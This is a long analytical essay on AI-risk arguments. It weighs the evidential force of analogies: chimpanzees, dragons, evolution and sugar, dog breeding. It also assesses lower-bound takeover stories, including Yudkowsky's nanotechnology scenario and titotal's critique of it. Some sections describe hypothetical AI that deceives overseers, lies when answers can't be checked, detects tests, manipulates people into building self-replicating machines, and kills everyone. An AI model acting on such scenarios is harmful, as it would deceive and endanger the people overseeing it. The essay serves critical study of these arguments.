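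| Humans and chimpanzees | A learning system open to small improvements | Small improvements bring only small gains in power | Such an improvement still awaits discovery, and developers won't already have had most of its benefit from weaker systems |
| Human culture | A learner whose results begin to accumulate | Learners gain power only at a steady rate | AI systems could learn a great deal that they don't yet keep |
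| Gorillas | A more capable party whose aims leave out the less capable one | The weaker party is safe if nobody means it harm | People will build such an AI, let it act on its own goals, and fail to make those goals take account of people |

All four rows describe the same species, so together they amount to a single case. If human ancestors had some rare luck that AI developers won't share, that luck could explain all four.

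## What a comparison needs before it counts as evidence

A single case, even a lucky one, can prove that something is possible, but it isn't enough for a forecast. Anyone who offers a comparison as evidence is claiming that it should change the probability of something about AI. Supporting that claim takes more than a resemblance. We have to know the facts about the source case, AI has to share the feature that produced the outcome there, and nobody should have picked the case because of how it turned out.

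All three conditions help ensure that we would be more likely to come across a case if the claim were true than if it were false. Otherwise, the case is not evidence for the claim. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is 1, the case is no evidence at all, however striking it is.

### Dragons and chain reactions

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that AI might improve slowly enough for people to keep it safe by comparing AI systems to unfriendly dragons that somebody is trying to enslave. How fast the dragons grow up hardly matters, they argue, because the mature dragons will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody can know whether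 slower growth would make them easier to make safe.

This is a sound objection to using dragons as evidence. The dragons roast their owner because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way, and they could have written the same story in a world where slow development makes AI perfectly safe. The story also assumes that an unfriendly dragon stays unfriendly however it is raised. If the owner could change a young dragon's temperament, a long childhood would give him more time to do it, and the speed of growth would matter a great deal.

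Even when its source is real, a comparison is weaker if people know little about what might be relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected Reid's argument for life on other planets for this reason. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, judged it less harshly because Reid's conclusion was so modest. We can't learn anything about an invented source beyond what its author put in.

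An invented source can still explain a claim and challenge anyone who thinks the opposite is true by definition. If someone says that slow growth *guarantees* safety, the dragons are a fair reply. But the argument behind them doesn't depend on the comparison. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways". They expect AI to keep improving, people to fall behind, and some collection of AIs eventually to be able to take the planet's resources. The outcome then depends on whether any part of that collection cares deeply about people. Each of these steps is open to dispute.

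Yudkowsky and Soares use a much better source in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, where they compare two nuclear chain reactions. In one, each neutron leads to 0.98 new neutrons on average, and in the other to 1.02. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the expected number after 500 rounds is

$$1000 \times 0.98^{500} \approx 0.04 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1000 \times 1.02^{500} \approx 20\text{ million}$$

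Physicists know why this happens, so the comparison shows that a small change in a process that feeds on itself can have enormous results. It is evidence about AI only if AI progress feeds on itself in a similar way, perhaps because AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say their best guess is that there is some important threshold, but that their argument doesn't require one.

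### Finding the feature that matters

Counting similarities is a poor way to tell whether AI shares the relevant feature. The encyclopedia gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars is freezing today, so it resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so this extra similarity is a reason to expect *less* life on Mars today.

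The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore first asks what connects the known similarities to the outcome in the source, and then whether any known difference would break that connection in the target. We don't always need to understand the cause. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He listed twelve properties that lightning and the fluid shared, including their colour, their crooked path and their ability to melt metals, but he knew of no causal link between these and the attraction to points. The pattern was still strong enough to make his guess reasonable, and he called for an experiment to test it.

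Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendly talk is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to talk that way. In Mechanize's essay, Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since he might be planning to poison everyone. We trust the cookies because we know that generosity is common among people and that very few coworkers are poisoners, and because nobody made him bake. If his employer had spent months rewarding him for every batch, we would learn less about his character from the cookies. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that the bad behaviour seen in current models looks human rather than alien, and the cookie comparison is reassuring about AI only if that argument is sound.

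### Chimpanzees, retrievers and the odds

Barnett suspected Cotra of choosing a chimpanzee over a golden retriever to suit her thesis, but Cotra said she had heard the comparison on an art podcast. It could still have been selected before it reached her, because people repeat stories about chimpanzees that tear off faces and rarely repeat stories about retrievers that live pleasant lives.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, explains why selection matters. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

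The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how he chose which tosses to report. If he chose those three tosses in advance, each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so the likelihood ratio is $2^3 = 8$ and the probability is 89%. If he reports every head he gets, the other seven tosses were tails, so the ratio is $2^3/2^7 = 1/16$ and the probability falls to 6%. If he reports three heads at random whenever he has at least three, the probability is about 59%.

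The same reasoning works for animals. *All the numbers in this example are invented.* Suppose you give a 20% probability to the hypothesis that good training generally leaves dangerous motives in place, in animals and AI systems alike. That is odds of 1 to 4. You write down every species that people have raised at home, draw one by lot, and only then look up its record. You would expect a dangerous animal with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The animal turns out to be dangerous, so

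$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.6}{0.3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33%. But if an arguer went looking for a dangerous animal and would have found one whether or not the hypothesis was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

| How the case reached you | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
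|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by lot, and dangerous | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 33% |
| Drawn by lot, and harmless | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| Dangerous, and the arguer would have found one either way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Dangerous, and the arguer could look through ten species drawn by lot | 0.9999 | 0.972 | 1.03 | 20.5% |

A fair draw can raise your probability only because it could also have lowered it. The calculation also assumes that facts about animals are evidence about AI. If upbringing and training had nothing important in common, the two probabilities would be equal and even a fair draw would leave you at 20%.

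The last row bears on a small dispute about how much to discount a one-sided case. *The Bottom Line* describes a clever arguer who writes his conclusion first, for whichever client pays more, and then looks for reasons. His argument is evidence only of who paid him. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that it is usually harder to make a convincing case for something false. That is true, but how much harder depends on what the arguer has to find. If he can search ten species, finding one dangerous animal is so easy that his success raises a probability of 20% by only half a percentage point. His success would be stronger evidence if he had to find a dangerous animal in every species you named.

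Yudkowsky also warns in the same essay against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. If you already know the subject well, including the best evidence for your own side, an opponent's bias gives you no reason to assume he has hidden more evidence in your favour, and the facts he presents still count.

### Choosing comparisons more fairly

Barnett's remedy, a search for all the relevant cases, requires deciding which cases are relevant. A home-raised chimpanzee could be classed as an ape, a wild animal in a house or a mind that people tried to shape, and the rate of disaster may differ greatly between those classes. One reader of his post called the argument that tends to follow "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. He suggested that a reference class is good to the extent that nobody disputes it. By that standard, superintelligence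 has no reference class as good as the one an insurer uses when it groups drivers by age.

Another reader proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible rival, then explaining why yours is better or where AI falls between the two. This is much easier than listing a whole class, and it can reveal what the disagreement is about. For example, pairing the chimpanzee with the retriever draws attention to breeding. In the invented example, drawing one dangerous and one harmless animal at random would multiply the odds by $2 \times 0.57$, which raises a probability of 20% only to about 22%.

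The rival comparison has to be a good one, though. Wiblin and Cotra discussed Google Maps as an alternative, but Barnett thought this made their opponents' position look weaker than it was, because well-informed optimists such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson don't think of AI as being like Google Maps.

The reader who complained about tennis also suggested treating analogies as low-grade evidence, below reference classes and models. A distinction by Daniela Bailer-Jones, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why models should rank higher. We judge an analogy by how similar its source and target are, but a model by how well it accounts for data about the target. For instance, if Brown and Young's scores for maze agents had failed to predict the choices they held back, we would have had a reason to reject the model.

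People can call something a model when it isn't one. Barnett described his expectations of AI as a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. A critic replied that he had given no explicit model or concrete predictions, and that the word "straightforward" also relies on a metaphor, since it suggests that moving in a straight line is simpler or safer. Unlike comparisons with chimpanzees, Barnett's trends are at least facts about AI. But an extrapolation can be as selective as an anecdote until somebody states which quantity is rising and what measurement would prove the forecast wrong.

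### Can "AI is different" defeat any base rate?

Suppose a skeptic does all this properly and finds that predictions of technological catastrophe have usually been wrong. A common reply is that AI is different. One critic of AI risk arguments thinks they depend mostly on this premise and that nothing could refute it. In the critic's view, proponents can always say that superintelligence falls outside every reference class and that enough intelligence gets around any obstacle, and nobody has described the system precisely enough to rule out whatever difference the argument needs.

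Some uses of the reply deserve this criticism, but others point out that AI lacks the feature that produced the base rate. For example, Barnett and colleagues observe that engineers made cars and planes much safer by building successive versions, watching what went wrong and fixing it. This works because the engineers survive the failures. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that sufficiently powerful AI would remove that feature, since at some point "failure kills the observer".

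That disanalogy is specific enough to argue about. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long stretch between an AI that can't resist anyone and one that can defeat everyone. Microsoft is already somewhere in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect developers to find and correct problems during this stretch, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The commenter answers that even if progress is gradual, the corrections still have to work on systems that nobody could safely test. Researchers can look for partial evidence by checking whether safeguards developed on weaker models keep working on stronger ones.

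"AI is different" is a poor reply when it would work equally well against any base rate. A speaker who uses it should be able to name the feature of the comparison cases that AI lacks and say what observation would change their mind. They should also apply the objection to analogies that support their own side. Someone who dismisses the history of car safety because superintelligence is too unlike cars would have trouble explaining why the history of pet chimpanzees is relevant.

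The critic adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should trust armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine even less. This is a good reason for modesty, but it counts against confident predictions of safety too. One reply is that different questions need different methods. The history of earlier technologies may be a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but it is a much worse guide to whether AI could do all intellectual work, because there was never a plausible way for television to do that.

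Rejecting a base rate also doesn't show that disaster is likely. Someone who shows that engineers can't learn from a superintelligence's failures has removed one reason to expect safety, but they still need a reason to think that the superintelligence would have dangerous goals. Yudkowsky and Soares draw theirs from evolution.

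## Evolution as evidence that trained AI will have the wrong goals

Chapter 4 of their book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", deals partly with why an AI trained to be helpful would turn out to want the wrong things, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*. The answer begins with animals. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet peacocks have huge tails that slow them down when they flee from predators, and people have invented sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. According to AI Frontiers, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection favoured a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for calories, and their descendants learned to make the taste without the calories.

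Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how people would live if they cared about fitness, and nobody lives that way. Such people would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they would turn down sweets that harmed them. A grandmother would babysit until she became a net drain on the family's resources, and then kill herself.

The argument from here to AI has five steps:

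1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. People nevertheless came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, which went along with fitness in ancestral conditions. Sweeteners and contraception now let them have these things without it.
3. Gradient descent also keeps whatever produces good results, and nobody writes the motives in.
4. So an AI *could* come out of training wanting something its developers did not intend, and act on it once it has more options than it had in training.
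5. So a powerful AI almost certainly *will*.

Steps 1 to 3 are enough to establish step 4, because one real species can show that something is possible. The book makes the claim in step 5, which is about probability. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review published the same day as the book, paraphrases it more mildly as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that selection or training produced it. This leads to "almost certainly bad" only if acceptable motives are a tiny share of those that training might produce, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Evolution would support their belief if AI training shared whatever made human motives diverge from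 fitness, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

Jacob Cannell, a contributor to LessWrong, rejects step 2. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with the pseudonymous critic TekhneMakre, he judges the outcome by counting genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humanity above 10,000. Over roughly the last 10,000 years, humans have remade the world in pursuit of their own aims, and it now contains an enormous number of human genes. He concludes that any gap between those aims and fitness has had an insignificant effect. If AI develops in a similar way, he expects AI systems as a population to be about as well aligned with us as humans are with evolution. He doesn't expect this of every individual system, since evolution didn't make every individual successful either.

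TekhneMakre prefers to look at what people do with the opportunities they have. Few men show much interest in donating sperm, and many couples who could raise children avoid conceiving. Technology is useful for almost any goal, so population growth is poor evidence of what people were aiming for. Cannell replies that some men go to extraordinary lengths to father children through sperm donation, even committing crimes that carry long prison sentences. TekhneMakre grants that there are a few such cases.

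In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every illness. They expect that many parents would be thrilled and that the treatment would eventually become ubiquitous, because people like having children and don't care about propagating DNA. Cannell distrusts forecasts like this. When TekhneMakre called humanity's genetic success temporary, Cannell replied that this assumed the conclusion. TekhneMakre thinks that people's present intentions are already part of the historical record.

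Cannell measures results, while TekhneMakre measures aims. Aims seem the better guide, because the argument is about an AI with many more options than it had in training, and because the results so far come from a period when people couldn't do without DNA. But Cannell's figures show that aims can differ from the selection criterion for hundreds of generations without harming the genes.

His reassurance also depends on there being many AI systems. He grants that one AI suddenly taking over would be like a single medieval person gaining control of the world by magic. He gives such a world a 50% to 90% chance of still scoring reasonably well on human fitness, and says this leaves a high probability of doom.

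TekhneMakre revised the claim, reasoning that natural selection doesn't plan and has no preferences about the long-run future, so it makes little sense to call anyone misaligned with its goals. TekhneMakre's new term, *selection-misalignment*, covers any process that selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that plans for another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects that evolution has no goals, but accepts that comparing evolution to a loss function could repair the argument.

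That repair leaves out the intentions of AI developers, which are separate from the loss function. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and get a system that pursues something else. Evolution had no intentions, so its history is no evidence about how often developers will reward the wrong thing.

People also disagree about how far humans have drifted. We still make art and seek friends, and most of us still want children, so the human case may show only that behaviour shifts by some unknown amount in new conditions. One defender of the argument replied that drives differ in how closely they determine behaviour. Blinking is almost a fixed action, whereas curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. Those ancient drives led people to eradicate smallpox, which is unlike anything our distant ancestors did. An AI's motives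 could likewise stay the same while its actions changed completely.

### Would a species that cared only about fitness be less worrying?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, accepts that training may not determine an AI's goals, but he doubts that humans' indifference to genetic fitness adds any reason to worry. He thinks we would probably have more reason for concern about AI if people *did* care only about spreading their genes. Such people would refrain from killing only when killing wouldn't help spread their genes. The equivalent AI would have a high training score as its only goal, and would be honest only as a means to it.

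Garfinkel suggested looking at how natural selection shaped our willingness to murder. Ancestors who killed at random were often killed or cast out for it, although killing was sometimes advantageous, and by high estimates there was about one killing for every four ancestors. Most people today find it very hard to murder anyone. The aversion is weaker for methods that didn't exist in the ancestral environment, such as drone strikes, and a small minority of people barely have it. He gave human evolution a B-minus as evidence on whether rewarding AI systems for not murdering people would produce systems that don't murder people. A commenter thought even that grade was too generous, because developers won't train AI in conditions like those our ancestors lived in.

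This affects how much evidence step 2 can provide. Anyone who would have found fitness-obsessed humans just as ominous can't treat ordinary humans as evidence of danger. Ordinary humans are, however, a counterexample to the belief that selecting for something always produces an agent that wants that thing for its own sake. In Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist calls that belief "a really dumb idea" and hopes the pessimist can talk people out of it.

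### Genes and parameters

Natural selection can change a brain only by changing the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which would fit in 750 megabytes. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, or about 135 for every base.

Barnett and colleagues think this difference undermines the analogy. The genome contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, so selection has only coarse control over motives. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a neural network. It would be hard to predict the network's quirks from the outer program's objective, but we can infer very little from that about a network that developers train directly, on data they know.

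Pope had made the related point that none of our distant ancestors had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none of them could value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. On this view, evolution had almost no chance of producing people who cared about fitness, so its failure doesn't show that the task is hard when the relevant concept is available. Language models can explain both inclusive genetic fitness and what their developers want. They therefore meet a condition for caring about these ideas that our ancestors didn't, although, as the dispute over genies showed, understanding an idea isn't the same as caring about it.

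Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the difference is important and think it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, they argue that our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so a few genes that made people into real friends were a simple solution. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, which makes that shortcut less necessary. They add that even evolution seldom finds it, since lions, for instance, routinely kill the cubs of other lions.

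The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Barnett and colleagues are right that finer control gives developers more influence over what a system does in the situations it trains on, but it doesn't follow that its behaviour elsewhere will be predictable. Gradient descent adjusted every parameter of the maze agents, yet they later went for a gem instead of the line they had been rewarded for reaching.

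Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires networks to learn a patchwork of friendly-looking patterns even when a simple friendly disposition would also fit the data. They accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, and critics such as Davis think this bias largely explains why neural networks generalise at all. Finding out how strong the bias is for something like honesty requires experiments on networks, and knowing the size of the genome doesn't help much.

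### Dogs, hens and tigers

Christiano thinks the most important disanalogy is that people can deliberately shape an AI's training. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, and one that suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion". If somebody bred humans to be friendly and *corrigible* (willing to accept correction), he expects they would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behaviour we see in people now. He finds it plausible that, if the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it would break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

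One essayist later developed this comparison using dogs. Breeders selected them for doing well in the surroundings people gave them, so it is misleading to fault dogs for not pursuing fitness in general. Over some ten thousand years, dogs acquired lower stress hormone levels than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essayist argued that gradient descent should do better still because it doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. Davis's optimist similarly observes that nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English. But the essayist admitted that superintelligent dogs might not build a world we would like, since they might replace us with owners who loved them more and played with them more often.

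Breeding also goes wrong. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. Davis's pessimist cites this and the insects that turned to cannibalism as reasons for distrust. The optimist replies that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what he is selecting for, since bullying may be the easiest way for a hen to lay more eggs than her neighbours. That reply is fair for hens but less comforting for AI, because developers would have to foresee every such shortcut in a much more complicated system, or catch it in time.

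A MIRI staff member, speaking for himself, answered Christiano's point with the example of tigers. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection camouflaged tigers from their prey but left them bright orange to human eyes. Training might likewise leave an AI with conspicuous faults wherever developers don't check. He added that dog breeders start with an animal whose nature they know and can change only so much, whereas AI developers start with something much less constrained. The tiger example explains the worry well, but it isn't evidence of how often developers overlook something that matters.

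Another critic pointed out that breeders never find out what dogs would do if they no longer needed people. An AI that works well as an assistant might one day be able to run its own technology without human supervision, which would give it new ways to satisfy whatever preferences it has. Dogs are good evidence that breeders can instil the dispositions they select for while they can keep checking, but poor evidence about what happens when the checking stops.

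Developers may not be the only ones selecting AI systems. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, and *The Selfish Machine* discusses the argument that advanced AI systems in a competitive economy will meet these conditions. The argument is that natural selection will literally act on AI, so it isn't an analogy. It depends on how much of the selection is done by customers and competitors, not on how closely gradient descent resembles evolution.

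### What people learn in one lifetime

Pope, like Barnett and colleagues, prefers a different source of evidence, the learning that happens in a single human brain. Like gradient descent, it directly changes the network that produces behaviour. Pope added that we can study billions of cases of it today, whereas humanity evolved only once, under conditions that biologists are still guessing at. He roughly estimated that forecasts of an AI's values should give human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%, with the rest going to other sources, including economics and machine learning results. He later shifted a good deal of the weight towards machine learning results.

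Barnett and colleagues give the example of a person raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. They say you can predict very reliably that this person will think so too. In their words, "You do get what you train for." The example is less clear-cut than it seems, since the medieval Church condemned such lending and Florence still had famous bankers.

Pope's claim was more careful. He accepted that people don't try to maximise their brain's reward signal. Most would refuse to press a button that maximised it if it also killed someone they loved. But their values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding, and he expected this to stay true if they became much more powerful. For example, a person who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to use that power to get rid of all dogs.

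One reader asked Pope to imagine a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up in human society. Pope agreed that it would probably learn to value very different things from humans, because it wouldn't have human reward circuitry. AI developers have to supply the counterpart of that circuitry themselves. Unlike parents, they can reward whatever they like, but they can't count on anything inherited.

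*Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the supplement, argues that an AI starts out even less like us. A child can imagine stubbing a toe and guess that it hurts, but an AI has no toes and must learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to someone shut in a box who has to predict what aliens will say to one another. An AI can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as you can predict how drunk people talk without getting drunk. This is a good reason not to infer values from imitation alone, but it doesn't show that imitation has no effect on an AI's motives, particularly when developers then reward the friendly answers.

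| Process | What it adjusts | Who chooses the conditions | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The genome | Nobody | Leaving more copies of one's genes |
| Selective breeding | The genome | Mostly the breeder | Traits that the breeder can observe and likes |
| Learning in one lifetime | Connections in the brain | Parents and society, in part | Whatever inherited reward circuits respond to |
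| Gradient descent | Every parameter of the network | Developers | A low loss, as developers define it |

Gradient descent resembles human learning in what it adjusts, and it resembles breeding in that people choose the conditions. Natural selection is the worst match in both respects, but of these three processes, only natural selection has produced general intelligence where there was none before.

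### The argument without evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against loose biological analogies. They write that in early 2023 it would have been a stretch at best to place language models at the small-mammal or insect stage of some ladder of life, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. Their own argument relies on one similarity, which is that both processes blindly adjust inner parts until the outward behaviour meets some standard.

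Anyone who thinks this feature causes trouble can argue from it directly. A commenter who replied to Garfinkel took that view, and thought that evolution hardly matters once you understand the abstract argument. That argument extends the point about the maze with red doors. Many different motives can produce the behaviour that training rewards, but lead to different behaviour in new situations. Which motive an AI ends up with depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Developers don't understand this bias well enough to be sure that it favours the motive they intended.

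Suppose developers reward an AI for answering truthfully, which they can do only when they know the answer. They might get a truthful AI, or one that tells the truth when they know the answer and lies for its own purposes when they don't. In this version of the argument, evolution is useful mainly as a counterexample to the assumption that the simplest solution must be the one we wanted.

The direct argument supports step 4 without any help from biology. Getting to step 5 takes a further claim about the bias. Imagine that one intended motive and $N$ unintended ones all fit the training data, that each unintended motive takes $k$ more bits to describe than the intended one, and that every extra bit halves the chance that training produces a motive. Then

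$$P(\text{intended}) = \frac{1}{1 + N \times 2^{-k}}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. With a thousand unintended motives, the intended one has a 99.9% chance if $k$ is 20 and a 3% chance if $k$ is 5. If the intended motive is the more complicated one, as Yudkowsky's essay on wishes would suggest, $k$ is negative and the chance is close to zero. The argument therefore has to show which motives training favours, not just that a great many fit the data. We can't learn this from the history of apes.

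If the argument is right, an AI should behave as intended in new situations when its training data ruled out the likely alternatives to the intended motive. If the intended motive and some easier one always led to the same behaviour in training, developers should expect goal misgeneralization. Adding examples where the two motives lead to different behaviour should help, as it did in CoinRun. The truthful AI in the example above should go wrong mainly on questions whose answers its developers couldn't check.

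Davis's characters discuss a network that trained on modular arithmetic, the kind we use with clocks, and learned a general procedure for it. The pessimist guesses that the shortest program to get such sums right for every number up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) would also get them right for larger numbers. But he insists that this is a fact about one kind of training data, one test and one method of search. The optimist agrees, and thinks researchers can learn enough such facts to choose their training data well. Here they disagree about how much researchers can find out in time, which is a much better question than whether people are like AI.

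*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the analogy is out of date because researchers can now observe directly how AI systems generalise from a given kind of training, and even poor evidence of that sort is better than evidence from evolution. They also know far more about the text a language model learned from than anyone knows about the lives of early humans. The misbehaviour of current models is a separate matter, but it is at least evidence about AI systems.

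Direct evidence is also limited, because a sufficiently capable model may be able to tell when developers are testing it with a fake chance to escape their control. Such tests rehearse the first time an AI's behaviour is critical for safety. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* distinguishes the problem of getting an AI's motives to generalise safely on that first try from the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Carlsmith thinks less human-like motives would make this problem harder, because people would find it harder to predict how such motives apply in a new case.

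## Takeover stories offered as lower bounds

An AI with dangerous motives would cause a catastrophe only if it could overcome the people trying to stop it, and doubters usually ask how it would do that. Yudkowsky's best-known answer is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest means of affecting the world would not find it difficult to become overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human industry. In his usual example, which involves nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), an AI designs microscopic machines that can copy themselves, gets people to make the first ones without knowing they are helping an AI, and lets the machines spread until they can kill everyone at once.

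Yudkowsky calls this story his "lower-bound model" and isn't predicting that an AI would do exactly this. The story rests on a *lower-bound argument*, which holds that if a human can think of a workable plan, a more capable AI has at least that plan. The AI may also have better plans that no human has thought of, so its chances are at least as good as the story suggests.

### The plan has to work

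Let $A$ be the set of plans that an AI could carry out, $v(p)$ the probability that plan $p$ would succeed, and $p_0$ the plan that a human thought of. If $p_0$ is in $A$, then

$$\max_{p \in A} v(p) \;\ge\; v(p_0)$$

Suppose an amateur notices that a house has an open window. A professional burglar can get in at least that way. But if the window has bars, $v(p_0)$ is zero, and the formula implies only that the professional's chance of success is at least zero. He may still get in through the roof, but the amateur's plan is no longer a reason to think he can.

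The amateur could have climbed through an open window himself, but Yudkowsky couldn't build the machines in his story, so his plan leaves the hardest steps to the AI. The story sets a high lower bound only if physics allows such machines and an AI could work out how to make them with the time and equipment it could get. Yudkowsky thinks that existing analyses of what nanotechnology could achieve are "sufficient to carry the point". He also recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of folded proteins, and says this objection has become less common since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to do it. That is a fair warning against assuming that a problem is too hard for AI. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and nobody has comparable data on self-copying machines.

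### What titotal found

In *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) checked the story against the research. Yudkowsky had called his machines "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase titotal traced to a tweet of September 2021 and couldn't find in any scientific paper. The closest real work was an attempt to build diamond-like structures by pushing atoms into place mechanically. It grew out of Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny factories that would assemble objects molecule by molecule. The researchers who took this up in the early 2000s hoped to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have tiny factories on the market by 2030.

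Nearly all of their work was theoretical. In one study they simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip, although a later paper claimed the germanium version would be reliable. Only one laboratory team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months his team had only a few poor images of a diamond surface, so it switched to silicon, which is easier to work with. As far as titotal could tell, the project never placed any carbon atoms on diamond.

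Moriarty told titotal that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and titotal guessed that such factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010.

Several readers objected that the slow progress of human scientists doesn't show what a superintelligence could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI scenario *AI 2027*, asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. He guessed about a 50% chance of some very powerful self-copying factory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. He and titotal were both about 95% confident that physics allows something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria, but they disagreed about how long it would take to find. An AI that relied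 on laboratory workers would have to go at their pace, titotal argued, and to replace them it would first have to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that with a whole nation helping, it might take less than a year.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50% figure, and said that titotal's numbers were no better. If his guess is right, the story still sets a lower bound, but only of 50%, and for the technology alone, assuming a million superintelligences and plenty of help. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would not find any of this difficult needs a bound close to 100%.

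### "Just a concrete example"

On LessWrong, some defenders of Yudkowsky replied that nothing important depended on nanotechnology. One of them, in the comments on titotal's post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, called a plan of this kind "just a concrete example" and said that it wasn't "load-bearing". Yudkowsky himself had called an older version of the story a "concrete illustration". In his reply to the post, he wrote that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond.

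The trouble with this defence is that a story can set a lower bound only if the plan in it would work. Experts are therefore entitled to check the plan, and their doubts lower the bound. Their doubts hardly matter if the story is only an illustration, but then it gives us no reason to think that an AI would win.

The commenters argued about this using the analogy of a ship. Alice keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert shows that the boilers are sound, and Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. One commenter wrote that she could be right but should be a little less confident than before. Another replied that the real worry was sabotage by MacGyver, the resourceful television hero, and that exploding the boilers was only one of his options. If this commenter's probability of disaster had been 56.4%, it would still be 56.4%. A critic answered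 that if people who fear MacGyver put forward the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship and none of them worked, we should surely be less confident that it will sink, so the failure of one should lower our confidence by some smaller amount. The critic is right, though how much smaller depends on how good the other nine are.

Some versions of the worry also depend more on nanotechnology than others. An AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, so it can't safely get rid of people until it can replace power stations, mines and factories. As another commenter pointed out, tiny self-copying factories would let it do this quickly and in secret. Without them, it would probably need a long build-up that people could notice. Titotal's findings therefore count mainly against stories in which everyone dies without warning.

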